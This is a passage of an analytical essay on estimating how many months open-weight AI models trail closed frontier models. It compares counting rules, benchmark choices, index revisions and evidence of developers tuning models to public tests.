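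Lambert has the same concern about the Artificial Analysis index. In February he warned that an average can hide a very different result on a single test. Two months later, *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) described open models as very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version of the visual puzzles), but unexpectedly strong on many other tests. Lambert expected open models to keep up in coding, where GitHub has a huge supply of public training data, and to struggle with newer tasks in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where more of the useful data is private.

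Hacking tests give some evidence of such a split. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute based its estimate of four to seven months on 70 tests of narrow skills, and that the lag was down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, for instance, performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The lag was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack. So the lag on narrow hacking skills understated the lag on longer attacks, and it was shrinking while Epoch AI's overall average had barely moved.

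## The view that the gap was smallest at DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since

*How far behind are open models?*, published by the team behind WeirdML on 28 May 2026, estimated that the best open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind the closed frontier on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The private-benchmark lag is much longer than Epoch AI's average of four months. Håvard Ihle, who runs WeirdML, and his co-authors also found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had been growing since. They had suspected in 2025 that it wasn't shrinking, because no open model had matched o1 on WeirdML after 11 months, but that evidence came from only one benchmark.

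### How the threshold clock works

The study covers 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. On each one, Ihle's team set a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each threshold, the team measured the time from when the first closed model crossed it to when the first open model did, and plotted that time at the open model's release date. This produced about 110 data points, and the team drew one smoothed trend through those from private benchmarks and another through those from public ones.

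R1, for example, crossed several benchmark thresholds that o1-preview had crossed first, with a lag of 4.3 months on each benchmark. When the same pair of models accounted for several thresholds on one benchmark, the team counted the pair once.

A single release can also close several gaps of different lengths. In the comments, a reader asked what would happen if DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, officially scored 40% or 52% on ARC-AGI-2. It would close a gap of about five months to models from November 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5, and gaps of eight or nine months to Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro, whose lower scores no open model had yet reached. One of the authors agreed that this sounded right. Raschka's method would give only the five-month gap, so the threshold clock tends to produce longer lags from the same scores.

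The method also assumes that each benchmark has tested all the important models. If a benchmark skipped a strong open model, the lag is measured to a later model that crosses the threshold, which makes it too long. The team therefore rejected thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the result significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first judgements and gave its reasons. The team overruled it in several cases, always to keep a data point it had rejected. These choices give the team some influence over the result, but others can check each one because the data, code and justifications are published.

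### Why public tests give a shorter lag

Ihle's team thinks open developers are partly training their models for the public benchmarks. The questions in these benchmarks are online, and if a developer doesn't filter them out of the training data, the model may memorise some answers. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known test goes up. Both are harder when the questions are secret.

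Closed developers can do these things too, so the explanation only works if open developers do them more. The authors suggest that large closed companies have more business customers and feedback from real use, so they care relatively less about benchmark scores. In Interconnects, Lambert similarly assumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to look as if they are always close behind the best closed models. But he calls it naive to attribute their success to overfitting alone, since the models are genuinely strong.

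Distillation could have the same effect without deliberate tuning. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho warned that distilled models may be more likely to do well on a particular set of benchmarks but less well in general.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found an even larger difference when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's own benchmarks, two of which had non-public questions, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

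| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | Not public | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (moving programs to another programming language) | Not public | 78% | 60% | 44% |

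DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on the mathematics test and was within 5 points of it on the other two public tests, but it was 16 or 17 points behind on the tests with non-public questions.

Secrecy may not be the whole explanation, however. The mathematics scores are so close to 100% that they leave little room for a gap, and porting a program is a different skill from answering a science question. DeepSeek's model was also 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on a hacking test that CAISI doesn't list among its held-out benchmarks. In Ihle's study, reasoning tests showed a longer lag than any other category, but all three were private, so the study can't show whether the subject or the secrecy was responsible.

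Self-reported scores could also explain part of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark, every threshold crossing by an open model in the study relies on scores that the team added by hand from public or self-reported sources. If developers report their best runs, open models appear to cross thresholds earlier than they did, which shortens the lag measured on public benchmarks even if nobody trained on the questions.

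### Reasons the private lag may be too long

Several of the acknowledged weaknesses would make open models look further behind than they are. One is a winner's curse. Scores vary from run to run, so the first model to cross a threshold has often had some luck. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early crossing.

Some closed developers have also had access to supposedly private questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and can see most of them. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its test puzzles off the internet, but to test a closed model it has to send them to the model's maker through an API. Open models run on other companies' servers, so their makers don't receive the puzzles this way. If this exposure raised the closed models' scores, the catch-up times were counted from too early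 a date. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI each appear in two versions, so the problem affects four of the eight private benchmarks.

Testers with secret questions often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data, and a faulty setup there can also lower a model's scores without the testers noticing. This probably isn't the main reason for the long lag, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud chips it managed itself, reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score, and still found an eight-month lag.

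Many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 have a different weakness, because the models' own developers reported them. About 70% of the scores for GSM8K, the school mathematics test, come from developers' technical reports. This makes the fall in the lag before R1 less certain than the rise after it.

But the data for 2026 are also limited. A commenter noted that METR's latest result for a Chinese model was for a November 2025 version of Kimi K2, and that ARC-AGI-2's was for Kimi K2.5, from January 2026. A co-author replied that DeepSeek V4 had so far shortened the gap less than expected, and that new scores could change the result.

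Despite these biases, the authors suspect that the gap is larger in real work than on the private benchmarks. They reason that developers tend to train on the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks, even when the exact questions are secret. They call this speculation, and none of their 17 benchmarks can test it.

### How much depends on DeepSeek-R1

The public and private trends have nearly the same shape, although they share no benchmarks. The authors say this "suggests (but does not demonstrate)" that the trend is real. Their caution is justified because the two sets of benchmarks share models. R1 has the same lag behind o1-preview on every benchmark, public or private, where those two models were first to cross a threshold. Many of the 110 data points therefore repeat the same few release dates, and one unusually fast release can lower both trends.

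The timing of R1 also guaranteed some very short lags. In January 2025 the oldest reasoning model was only four months old, so the lag could not exceed about four months on any score that only reasoning models had reached. By May 2026 it could exceed twenty months. R1 did not reach some of o1's scores, including those on WeirdML, and the lags on those scores kept growing until later open models reached them. A single advance by OpenAI could therefore produce short lags in January 2025 and longer ones afterwards, which would look like a growing gap.

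Epoch AI's index shows the lag growing during 2025. The claim that the gap was smallest at R1 is weaker, because both Epoch AI's index and Raschka's figures put Llama 3.1 405B closer to the frontier in July 2024. Llama does less well on the threshold clock because that measure counts how long GPT-4 had led before Llama caught up. Repeating the analysis with only Chinese open models gave basically the same results from Llama 3.1 onwards, but a notably longer lag before it.

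### What Chinese developers say about the gap

Some of the companies trying to catch up have also said that the gap may be growing. At a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Tang Jie, founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, warned against thinking that Chinese models had overtaken American ones. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang said the gap "might still be widening" because most American models are closed, and that open-source success made Chinese developers feel good. Tang seems to have meant that being the best open model is little evidence of being close to the best closed one.

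Tang gave no measurements, but the remark deserves some weight because it went against the company's interest in looking competitive. Zhipu AI had joined the Hong Kong stock exchange that same month (Wang, 2026, *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains*).

Others at the summit were cautious too. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times greater than China's, and that his team used most of its own to deliver existing products. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported Lin's estimate that a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. But that chance could be low even if the lag were steady. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who used to work at OpenAI, thought Chinese teams could reproduce a proven method within months but were weaker at finding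 new ones.

DeepSeek made a more specific argument a month before the summit. Liu, Mei, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the technical report for the company's new model, wrote that open models were still improving but that closed ones had sped up much more. As a result, the gap "appears to be widening", especially on complex tasks. They blamed three weaknesses of open models:

- Most used a standard form of attention, the mechanism that relates each piece of text to the others, which becomes very expensive on long texts.
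- Their developers spent too little computing power on post-training.
- As agents, they were worse at following instructions and at coping with unfamiliar tasks.

DeepSeek designed V3.2 to fix all three. Its attention mechanism uses less compute because it processes only selected parts of the earlier text. The company also raised its spending on post-training to more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, and generated over 1,800 artificial environments for training the model on agentic tasks.

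The report gives V3.2 a score of 93.1% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, close to GPT-5's 94.6%. On MCP-Mark, a test of using software tools, V3.2 scored 38.0%, nearly double the 20.4% of Kimi K2 Thinking, another open model, but well short of GPT-5's 50.9%.

DeepSeek also tested several models on 50 of its newly generated agentic tasks. V3.2-Exp, the experimental version that had helped create them, solved 12% on the first attempt, compared with 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62% for GPT-5. No developer could have trained on these tasks beforehand, so the result fits the view that the gap is larger on unfamiliar tests. But the comparison may be somewhat unfair to V3.2-Exp, because the process deliberately made tasks harder.

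Liu and colleagues say in their conclusion that V3.2 still knows less about the world than the leading closed models, which they attribute to less training compute. It also needs more text to reach an answer of the same quality. A version of V3.2 that reasons at greater length came within 7 points of Gemini 3 Pro's rating of 2,708 on Codeforces, a programming competition site, but used about 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with Gemini's 22,000. Measuring the lag by scores alone leaves out this difference.

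The report is better evidence for the causes of the gap than for its growth. It does not measure the gap over time, and its authors had an obvious reason to describe a growing problem, because they were about to present a model that they said narrowed the gap significantly.

Ho thinks the gap could grow because of differences in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined. Ho thinks the overall compute gap has probably not changed much so far, but American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls limit China's supply of chips. In April 2026, Ho thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the following two or three years.

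### Releases after May 2026

The study's published figures stop in May 2026, before several of the strongest open models came out. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API in October.

Most later measurements suggest that the gap stopped growing. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind in its April test, but later judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. Clark reported that the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the gap in hacking skills also fell. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the new model would be the closest an open model had come to the frontier since R1. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro later came closer than R1 had.

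However, the size of the gap still depends on the test. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's main index, level with Kimi K3 and only 3 points below Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In Z.ai's own tests, it got the best score of any model on CyberGym, which asks a model to find and confirm security flaws. But it trailed the leading closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. Open models were about seven months behind on a new Epoch AI test that asks questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

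Kimi K3 had an even wider spread of results. scaling01 estimated that it was about a month and a half behind the best American models on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on a preliminary ECI score. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 ranked first in a public vote on web-page coding. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it scored only about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. OpenAI's access to the problems can't easily explain the gap, since some of Anthropic's models scored that high too.

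## How the counting rule changes the number of months

Analysts can agree on every benchmark score and still publish different lags, because they may be measuring different things. Raschka's data allow at least three correct lags for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. It was also the first open model on his chart to match Claude Fable 5, and its weights came out 148 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, which gives the third lag.

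### Looking back and looking forward

Let F(t) be the closed frontier at time t, meaning the best score that any publicly available closed model has reached by then. Let O(t) be the same for open-weight models. The two lags are:

backward-looking lag at time t = t − (earliest time s at which F(s) ≥ O(t))

forward-looking lag of a closed model released at time s = (earliest time t at which O(t) ≥ F(s)) − s

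An invented example has three closed releases and two open ones:

| Month | New release | Closed frontier, F | Open frontier, O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closed model scoring 50 | 50 | below 50 |
| 14 | Closed model scoring 60 | 60 | below 50 |
| 16 | Open model scoring 52 | 60 | 52 |
| 18 | Closed model scoring 75 | 75 | 52 |
| 22 | Open model scoring 70 | 75 | 70 |

If we look back from month 16, when the open score is 52, the lag is 2 months, because the closed frontier stayed at 50 until it jumped to 60 at month 14. At month 22 the open score is 70, which the closed frontier first passed at month 18, so the lag is 4 months.

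If we count forward from when a closed model first reached a score, open developers took 16 months to match 50 and 8 months to match 60 (from month 14 to month 22). They have not yet matched 75.

Just before month 16, the open frontier was at a level that closed models had passed at least 16 months earlier. A new open model then cut the backward-looking lag to 2 months. The lag grew by a month every month, reached 8 just before month 22, and dropped to 4 with the next release. One analyst could compare the low points and report that the lag had doubled from 2 months to 4, while another could compare the peaks and report that it had halved from 16 to 8, and both would be right. A backward-looking lag measured on release day gives the low point, while a forward-looking lag gives the peak just before the release. This is largely why Llama 3.1 405B can be both 71 days and 16 months behind.

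One weakness of the backward-looking lag is that an improvement in the leading closed model doesn't affect it until a better open model comes out, because the lag depends only on when closed models reached the open model's level. For example, the closed release at month 18 widened the score gap from 8 points to 23, but the lag that month was 4 months with or without the release.

Other published rules give different lags. *How far behind are open models?* measures the time from when a closed model first reaches a score threshold to when an open model does. With thresholds 5 points apart, the open release at month 16 is 16 months behind at 50 points. The open release at month 22 is 8 months behind at 55 and 60 points, and 4 months behind at 65 and 70. CAISI uses least squares to fit trend lines to the frontier models' scores. A straight line fitted to the three closed releases reaches 52 points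 before month 3, which puts the first open model about 13 months behind.

| Rule | Open release at month 16 | Open release at month 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking lag | 2 months | 4 months |
| Threshold clock | 16 months | 8 months and 4 months |
| Distance from a trend line | 13 months | 4.5 months |

Open developers seem to be falling behind under the backward-looking rule but catching up under the other two. The trend line gives a long first lag because it assumes closed models improved steadily between month 0 and month 14. This assumption may describe progress inside the companies fairly well, but no public model had the scores in between at the time.

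Analysts also have to decide which open models to include. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the backward-looking formula to Artificial Analysis's main index, but only for the 23 of 324 open models that beat every earlier open model. Under that rule, Amazon's Ergo would drop out of Raschka's list because Kimi K3.1 Pro already had a higher score, and the average lag at release would fall from 107 days to 90.

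### Levels that no open model has reached

A forward-looking lag can be measured only after an open model has caught up. In the example, the two completed lags average 12 months. That average excludes the closed score of 75, which no open model has reached yet. If open developers take 20 months to reach it, the average of all three lags will be nearly 15 months.

Leaving out unmatched levels distorts recent estimates the most. Suppose a closed developer releases a model every month, and open developers match half of these models after 3 months and the other half after 9. The true average is 6 months. But an analyst who looks at models released between 4 and 8 months ago will find only the 3-month matches and report an average of 3 months. Older models have had time for the slower matches too, so their average is still 6 months. A chart of these lags would show open developers catching up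 faster, even though their speed had not changed.

This problem could affect the SemiAnalysis trend, because its three intervals are forward-looking lags that had already ended. Claude Opus 4.5 was about nine months old when Cloutier and colleagues published their study in August 2026, so any completed lag behind it had to be shorter than that. The figure for the agentic era was therefore unlikely to be much higher than the reasoning era's 8.5 months.

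Epoch AI's first study has a similar omission. It averaged the time between the closed and open lines only over the score levels "where such lines can be drawn", which excludes levels that only closed models had reached. By the end of October 2025, OpenAI's o3 had been available for six and a half months, and no scored open model had reached its level. That wait was already longer than the published average of 3.5 months. Some open models had no score yet, but the average still leaves out the levels where open models had the most catching up to do.

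One solution is to record each unmatched level as a wait of at least the number of months so far, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. The other is to date each lag by the open model's release, as the threshold clock does. Ihle's team chose the second method so that a current estimate would be comparable with earlier ones, since the estimate for any date includes only the waits that an open model has just ended.

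The second method, however, can't predict how long the newest closed models will stay ahead. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute based its estimate on matches between open models and older closed ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill since the institute began testing. The institute warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

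### What counts as a match

Benchmark scores are noisy, so an open model that scores slightly below a closed one may really be just as good. Epoch AI's second study, which covers January to May 2026, deals with this by resampling. Epoch AI describes the procedure as follows:

1. Draw a new set of benchmark results at random from the full set, with replacement, so that some results appear more than once and others not at all.
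2. Refit the whole index to the new set, which gives each model a slightly different ECI score.
3. Repeat this to build up a large number of samples.
4. For each day, take the best open model and compare it with every past closed leader, sample by sample. Count it as level with a closed leader if it has the higher score in at least 5% of the samples.
5. Find the latest date on which the leading closed model was one that the open model had matched in this sense. The lag is the number of days since then.

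The final figure is the average over all the days in the period.

Comparing the models within each sample matters because their scores tend to move together. For example, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.5, with an interval from 150.8 to 161.4. Both intervals extend about 3 points below the score and 8 points above it, as they do for most recent models, which suggests that a sample that raises one model's score usually raises the others. Checking only whether the intervals overlap would treat far too many models as equals.

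The 5% rule is lenient because an open model still counts as level with a closed one if it scores lower in 94 samples out of 100. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026, shows why the choice has such a large effect. The table gives its lag at release, depending on the latest closed leader that it counts as having matched:

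| Latest closed leader matched | Its score compared with Kimi K2.6 | Date a better closed model came out | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 1.4 points lower | 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9 points higher | 11 December 2025 | 130 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.6 points higher | 5 February 2026 | 74 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.3 points higher | 19 February 2026 | 60 days |

Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 had matched GPT-5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, so it was 153 days, or five months, behind. By 28 May, the last day of the study, the lag had grown to 191 days. The 5% rule could put it in a lower row, depending on the paired samples. Allowing a deficit of 2.6 points is enough to halve the lag.

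The earlier open leaders of 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, were further behind. Under the strict rule, Epoch AI's listed scores give an average lag of about seven months for the whole period. Epoch AI reports six, perhaps because it used an earlier fit of the index.

Both rules bias the count. The strict one treats a deficit of a tenth of a point as a real difference, while the lenient one decides every doubtful case in the open model's favor. If a model has few benchmark results, its score varies more between samples, so it is more likely to win 5% of them. A poorly tested open model can therefore look closer to the frontier than a well-tested one with the same score.

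An equally defensible rule would count an open model as caught up only if it is clearly better than the closed model. Kimi K2.6 scores only 1.6 points more than GPT-5. If that lead is too small to be clear, the lag would start no later than GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025, so it would be at least 256 days.

A simpler approach is to count from the release of the closed model that performs most like the open one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) does this when it compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2. This approach gives longer lags because the count starts when the closed model came out, not when a better one replaced it at the frontier. Kimi K2.6's closest match among the closed leaders is GPT-5 Pro, released on 7 October 2025, so Kimi's lag would be 195 days instead of 153.

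### Which dates to use

Closed models often have several possible starting dates. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. Open developers outscored it with Kimi K2.5 9.4 months after the release, or 13.2 months after the announcement. The release date is usually the better choice, because before then the public couldn't use o3 and OpenAI could still change it.

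Previews are harder to date because people can use them, but they may not be finished. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and released the final version 84 days later, on 17 June. Epoch AI lists the two versions separately and scores the June one more than 1.5 points higher. Combining the June score with the March date would make the closed frontier appear to reach that score nearly three months too early.

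Making the same mistake with an open model makes the lag too short. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, R1-0528 has two dates, 28 May 2025 for that version and 20 January 2025 for the original DeepSeek-R1. Using the January date with the May version's score would shorten the lag by 128 days.

The lag for Kimi K3, like that for Kimi K3.1 Pro, depends on whether the count ends at the model's first release or at the publication of its weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Raschka counts 95 days to the weights, but the lag to the first release is 84 days.

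The right date to count depends on the purpose. Customers can switch to a cheaper rival as soon as its API opens. The release of the weights matters more to people worried about misuse, because until then the developer can still monitor and block users. UK AISI therefore planned to add Kimi K3 to its comparison only after the weights came out. But waiting for the weights would have left defenders without warning, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the deadline for their release.

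### Closed models that the public can't use

All these rules define the closed frontier by public releases, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low partly because leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include an unreleased Google DeepMind system from May 2026, the AI co-mathematician, but the system has no ECI score and so doesn't affect the estimated lag.

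If the scores are accurate, an estimate based on public models is a lower bound on the lag behind the best existing model. The best closed model in existence is always at least as good as the best public one, so it must have reached any given score at the same time or earlier. In the invented example, suppose the model that scored 75 had existed inside the company since month 15. At month 22, the open model would be 4 months behind the public frontier but 7 months behind the best existing model.

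Mythos Preview shows roughly how large the effect can be. UK AISI saw the model's jump in hacking skill in April 2026, when Anthropic was offering Mythos only to selected organisations. Claude Fable 5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the public version of Mythos, came out on 9 June. A count that starts with Fable 5 leaves out about two months, plus any time Anthropic had Mythos before April.

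The score gap also depends on whether restricted models are counted. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21, compared with 41 for the publicly released GPT-5.5 and 57 for the restricted Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 was about 19 points behind the public model and 36 behind the restricted one.

The lower bound applies to the lag between the models people can download and the best closed models that exist, but not to the lag between developers, because open developers also have finished models they haven't released. If Moonshot AI held a model back for three months and Anthropic held its equivalent back for two, the public lag would be a month longer than the lag between the two developers.

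## How the choice of benchmark changes the number of months

In mid-2026, two analysts measured how far behind open models were with data from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis, and reached opposite conclusions. Yaroslav Bulatov, who publishes as yaroslavvb, used the company's main Intelligence Index, on which the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus. By June 2026 the lag was between 2 and 3.5 months.

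Dborin, the founder of Doubleword, which sells access to hosted models, started from a similar chart and repeated the calculation on 18 Artificial Analysis measures. The average lag was just under five months, and its trend line was almost flat. On the coding measure, open models had gone from 15 months behind to only one or two, but on most of the others the lag had grown moderately. In the average, a fall of 13 or 14 months on one measure would cancel a rise of about 0.8 months on each of the other 17.

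The forecast that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026 used only the main index. Dborin meant it partly as a joke, first telling readers to liquidate their pensions and then showing them the flat average. Kimi K3.1 Pro was in fact still three months behind on that date, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it more than 10 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index.

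Six weeks earlier the forecast had looked much better. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page listed the model at 55 points, only 3 fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. Days later the company moved to a harder version of the index, on which Kimi scores 46. Developers of closed models also released new models in those weeks, so the harder index explains only part of the wider gap.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

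A test separates two models well only if its difficulty is close to their ability. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows how quickly a test stops being useful. Take two models with abilities of 140 and 150, and three invented tests with a slope of 0.2:

| Difficulty of the test | Weaker model (140) | Stronger model (150) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| 145 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
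| 170 | 0.2% | 1.8% |

On the easiest test, the models differ by one or two questions in a hundred. An analyst could easily conclude that the weaker one had caught up, although 10 ECI points equaled more than eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The test is saturated, meaning the leader's score has no room to rise as the model improves, so a follower that later reaches a similar score appears to have closed the whole gap.

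*Open and Closed* (2026), a study by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, orders its benchmarks from most to least saturated. Open and closed models have both largely solved GSM8K's school mathematics problems and HumanEval's short coding problems. On MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, the best closed models score around 90% and the best open ones 83%. RedMonk cautions that part of this gap may be because developers of newer models often report other mathematics tests instead.

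Benchmarks now saturate quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June 2026 and GPQA Diamond, a science test, in September because both had saturated.

The hardest test in the table has the opposite problem, a floor effect. Both models fail nearly every question, so a few lucky answers can decide which one ranks higher. Bulatov applied the June 2026 version of the index to models going back to 2023, and warns that the order of the oldest ones is noisy. Bulatov removed one of them, Solar Mini, by hand because the index ranked it above Mixtral 8x7B, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-72B, which were stronger open models of the time.

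Noise of this kind may also have inflated the 9.8-month peak. On the ECI, DeepSeek V3 scores about 6 points above Claude 3 Opus and was only about three and a half months behind the closed frontier at its release. If DeepSeek V3 had scored slightly higher on Bulatov's index, the count of months could have started from a newer closed model, which would make the peak lower and the later fall less steep.

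### When the index changes

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists five substantial revisions in 2026, from version 4.0 in January to version 5.0 in October. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the January revision cut the top score from 73 to 50 or below.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag. The backward-looking lag depends only on which models score at least as high as which others, so taking 20 points off every model would leave it unchanged. But new tests don't lower every score equally:

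| Change of version | Open-weight model | Closed model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 4.1 (April to June 2026) | Kimi K2.6: 54 to 43 | GPT-5.5: 60 to 55 | 6 to 12 points |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3 (August to September 2026) | GLM-5.3: 60 to 44 | Claude Opus 5: 63 to 51 | 3 to 7 points |

In both cases, the gap between two already released models at least doubled. The June revision also lowered the score of a closed model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 57 to 46, and Kimi K2.6 stayed 3 points behind it. Artificial Analysis said in its announcement that version 4.1 shifted towards agentic tasks. Kimi and Gemini were probably both weaker than GPT-5.5 at these tasks.

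That revision also changed the lag measured in months. Bulatov includes an open model in the chart only if it beats every earlier one. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 52 points, 2 fewer than Kimi K2.6, which had come out in the same week. With those scores, DeepSeek's model wouldn't have qualified. On version 4.1 it led 44 to 43, so it was included, and its lag of 2.2 months became the smallest on record.

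Updating a benchmark can also change a model's score. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade some answers and updated one test, which raised scores slightly. Kimi K3 had 57 points in July and 60 later in August.

A chart that combines scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index mixes changes in the tests with changes in the models. To avoid this, *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) keeps the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separate and records the date of each set. Artificial Analysis now plots progress over time on its *AI Trends* page with the Progress Index instead. Like the ECI, the Progress Index estimates each model's ability statistically.

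### A bad result inside a good average

Artificial Analysis's results for single tests show wider gaps than the 6 points between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The three best open models scored 34% to 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5. They scored 43% to 46% on difficult command-line tasks, compared with 61%, and 4% to 12% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, compared with 27%.

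The physics result hardly affects the average because CritPt had a weight of 6% in version 4.1. A deficit of 15 percentage points on it lowers a model's index score by less than one point. A physicist choosing between these models would learn very little from their overall scores.

One very good result can also mislead. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking ranked second to GPT-5 on a separate index of agentic skills. Artificial Analysis said at the time that this was mostly due to the model's 93% score on a simulated customer-service test. It has since replaced that test with a harder one set in a bank.

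Lambert argues for "no averaging across our evaluation suite" when presenting Olmo, the open models built at the research institute Ai2. But reporting each benchmark separately gives several lags instead of one. By RedMonk's count, open models took two months to match GPT-4o on HumanEval and up to seven on other tests. They matched Claude Opus 4.6 after three months on GPQA Diamond and after one month on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified.

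### Training towards public tests

Ihle's team and CAISI found longer lags on private benchmarks, which is the main evidence that open developers train towards public ones. Artificial Analysis responded to the same concern in September 2026 by doubling the weight of tests with secret questions or answers to 40%, which it said would make its index harder to game. That weight rose to 45% in version 4.3 and to more than half in version 5.0.

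GLM-5.3 fell further behind Claude Opus 5 as the share of secret tests rose, which would be expected if its developers had trained it towards the public tests. But the new tests were also harder and more realistic, so the wider gap can't be attributed to secrecy alone.

Alibaba's Qwen models have attracted the most suspicion. Lambert reported numerous complaints that Alibaba had tuned Qwen 3.5 to benchmarks, although errors in Alibaba's own API may have caused some of the model's odd behaviour. The small Qwen 3.8 27B later scored 52, one point behind open models roughly 30 to 60 times its size, a result that Willison called "truly astonishing". On version 5.0.1 it scores 20 and GLM-5.3 scores 32, a gap of 12 points. In August the gap was 8 points, on a scale where both scored much higher. The wider gap could be a sign of tuning, but an untuned small model might also struggle with long agentic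 tasks.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a counterexample. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked it second only to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a private test built from simulated business projects lasting several weeks. It came first on another test with secret tasks, which measures how well models automate work across business software. Memorising published questions can't explain these results.

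Developers' self-reported scores add to the problem. RedMonk lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 81% on SWE-bench Verified and warns that most benchmark scores come from the models' makers. That score would put DeepSeek V4 Pro ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, but it was 5 points behind when CAISI tested both. The difference could come from the software that connects a model to its tools or from the number of attempts, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek trained on the test.

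### Hosts that lower an open model's score

Some companies that host open models save money by storing the weights at lower precision or limiting the length of answers. A tester who uses such a host will overestimate the lag.

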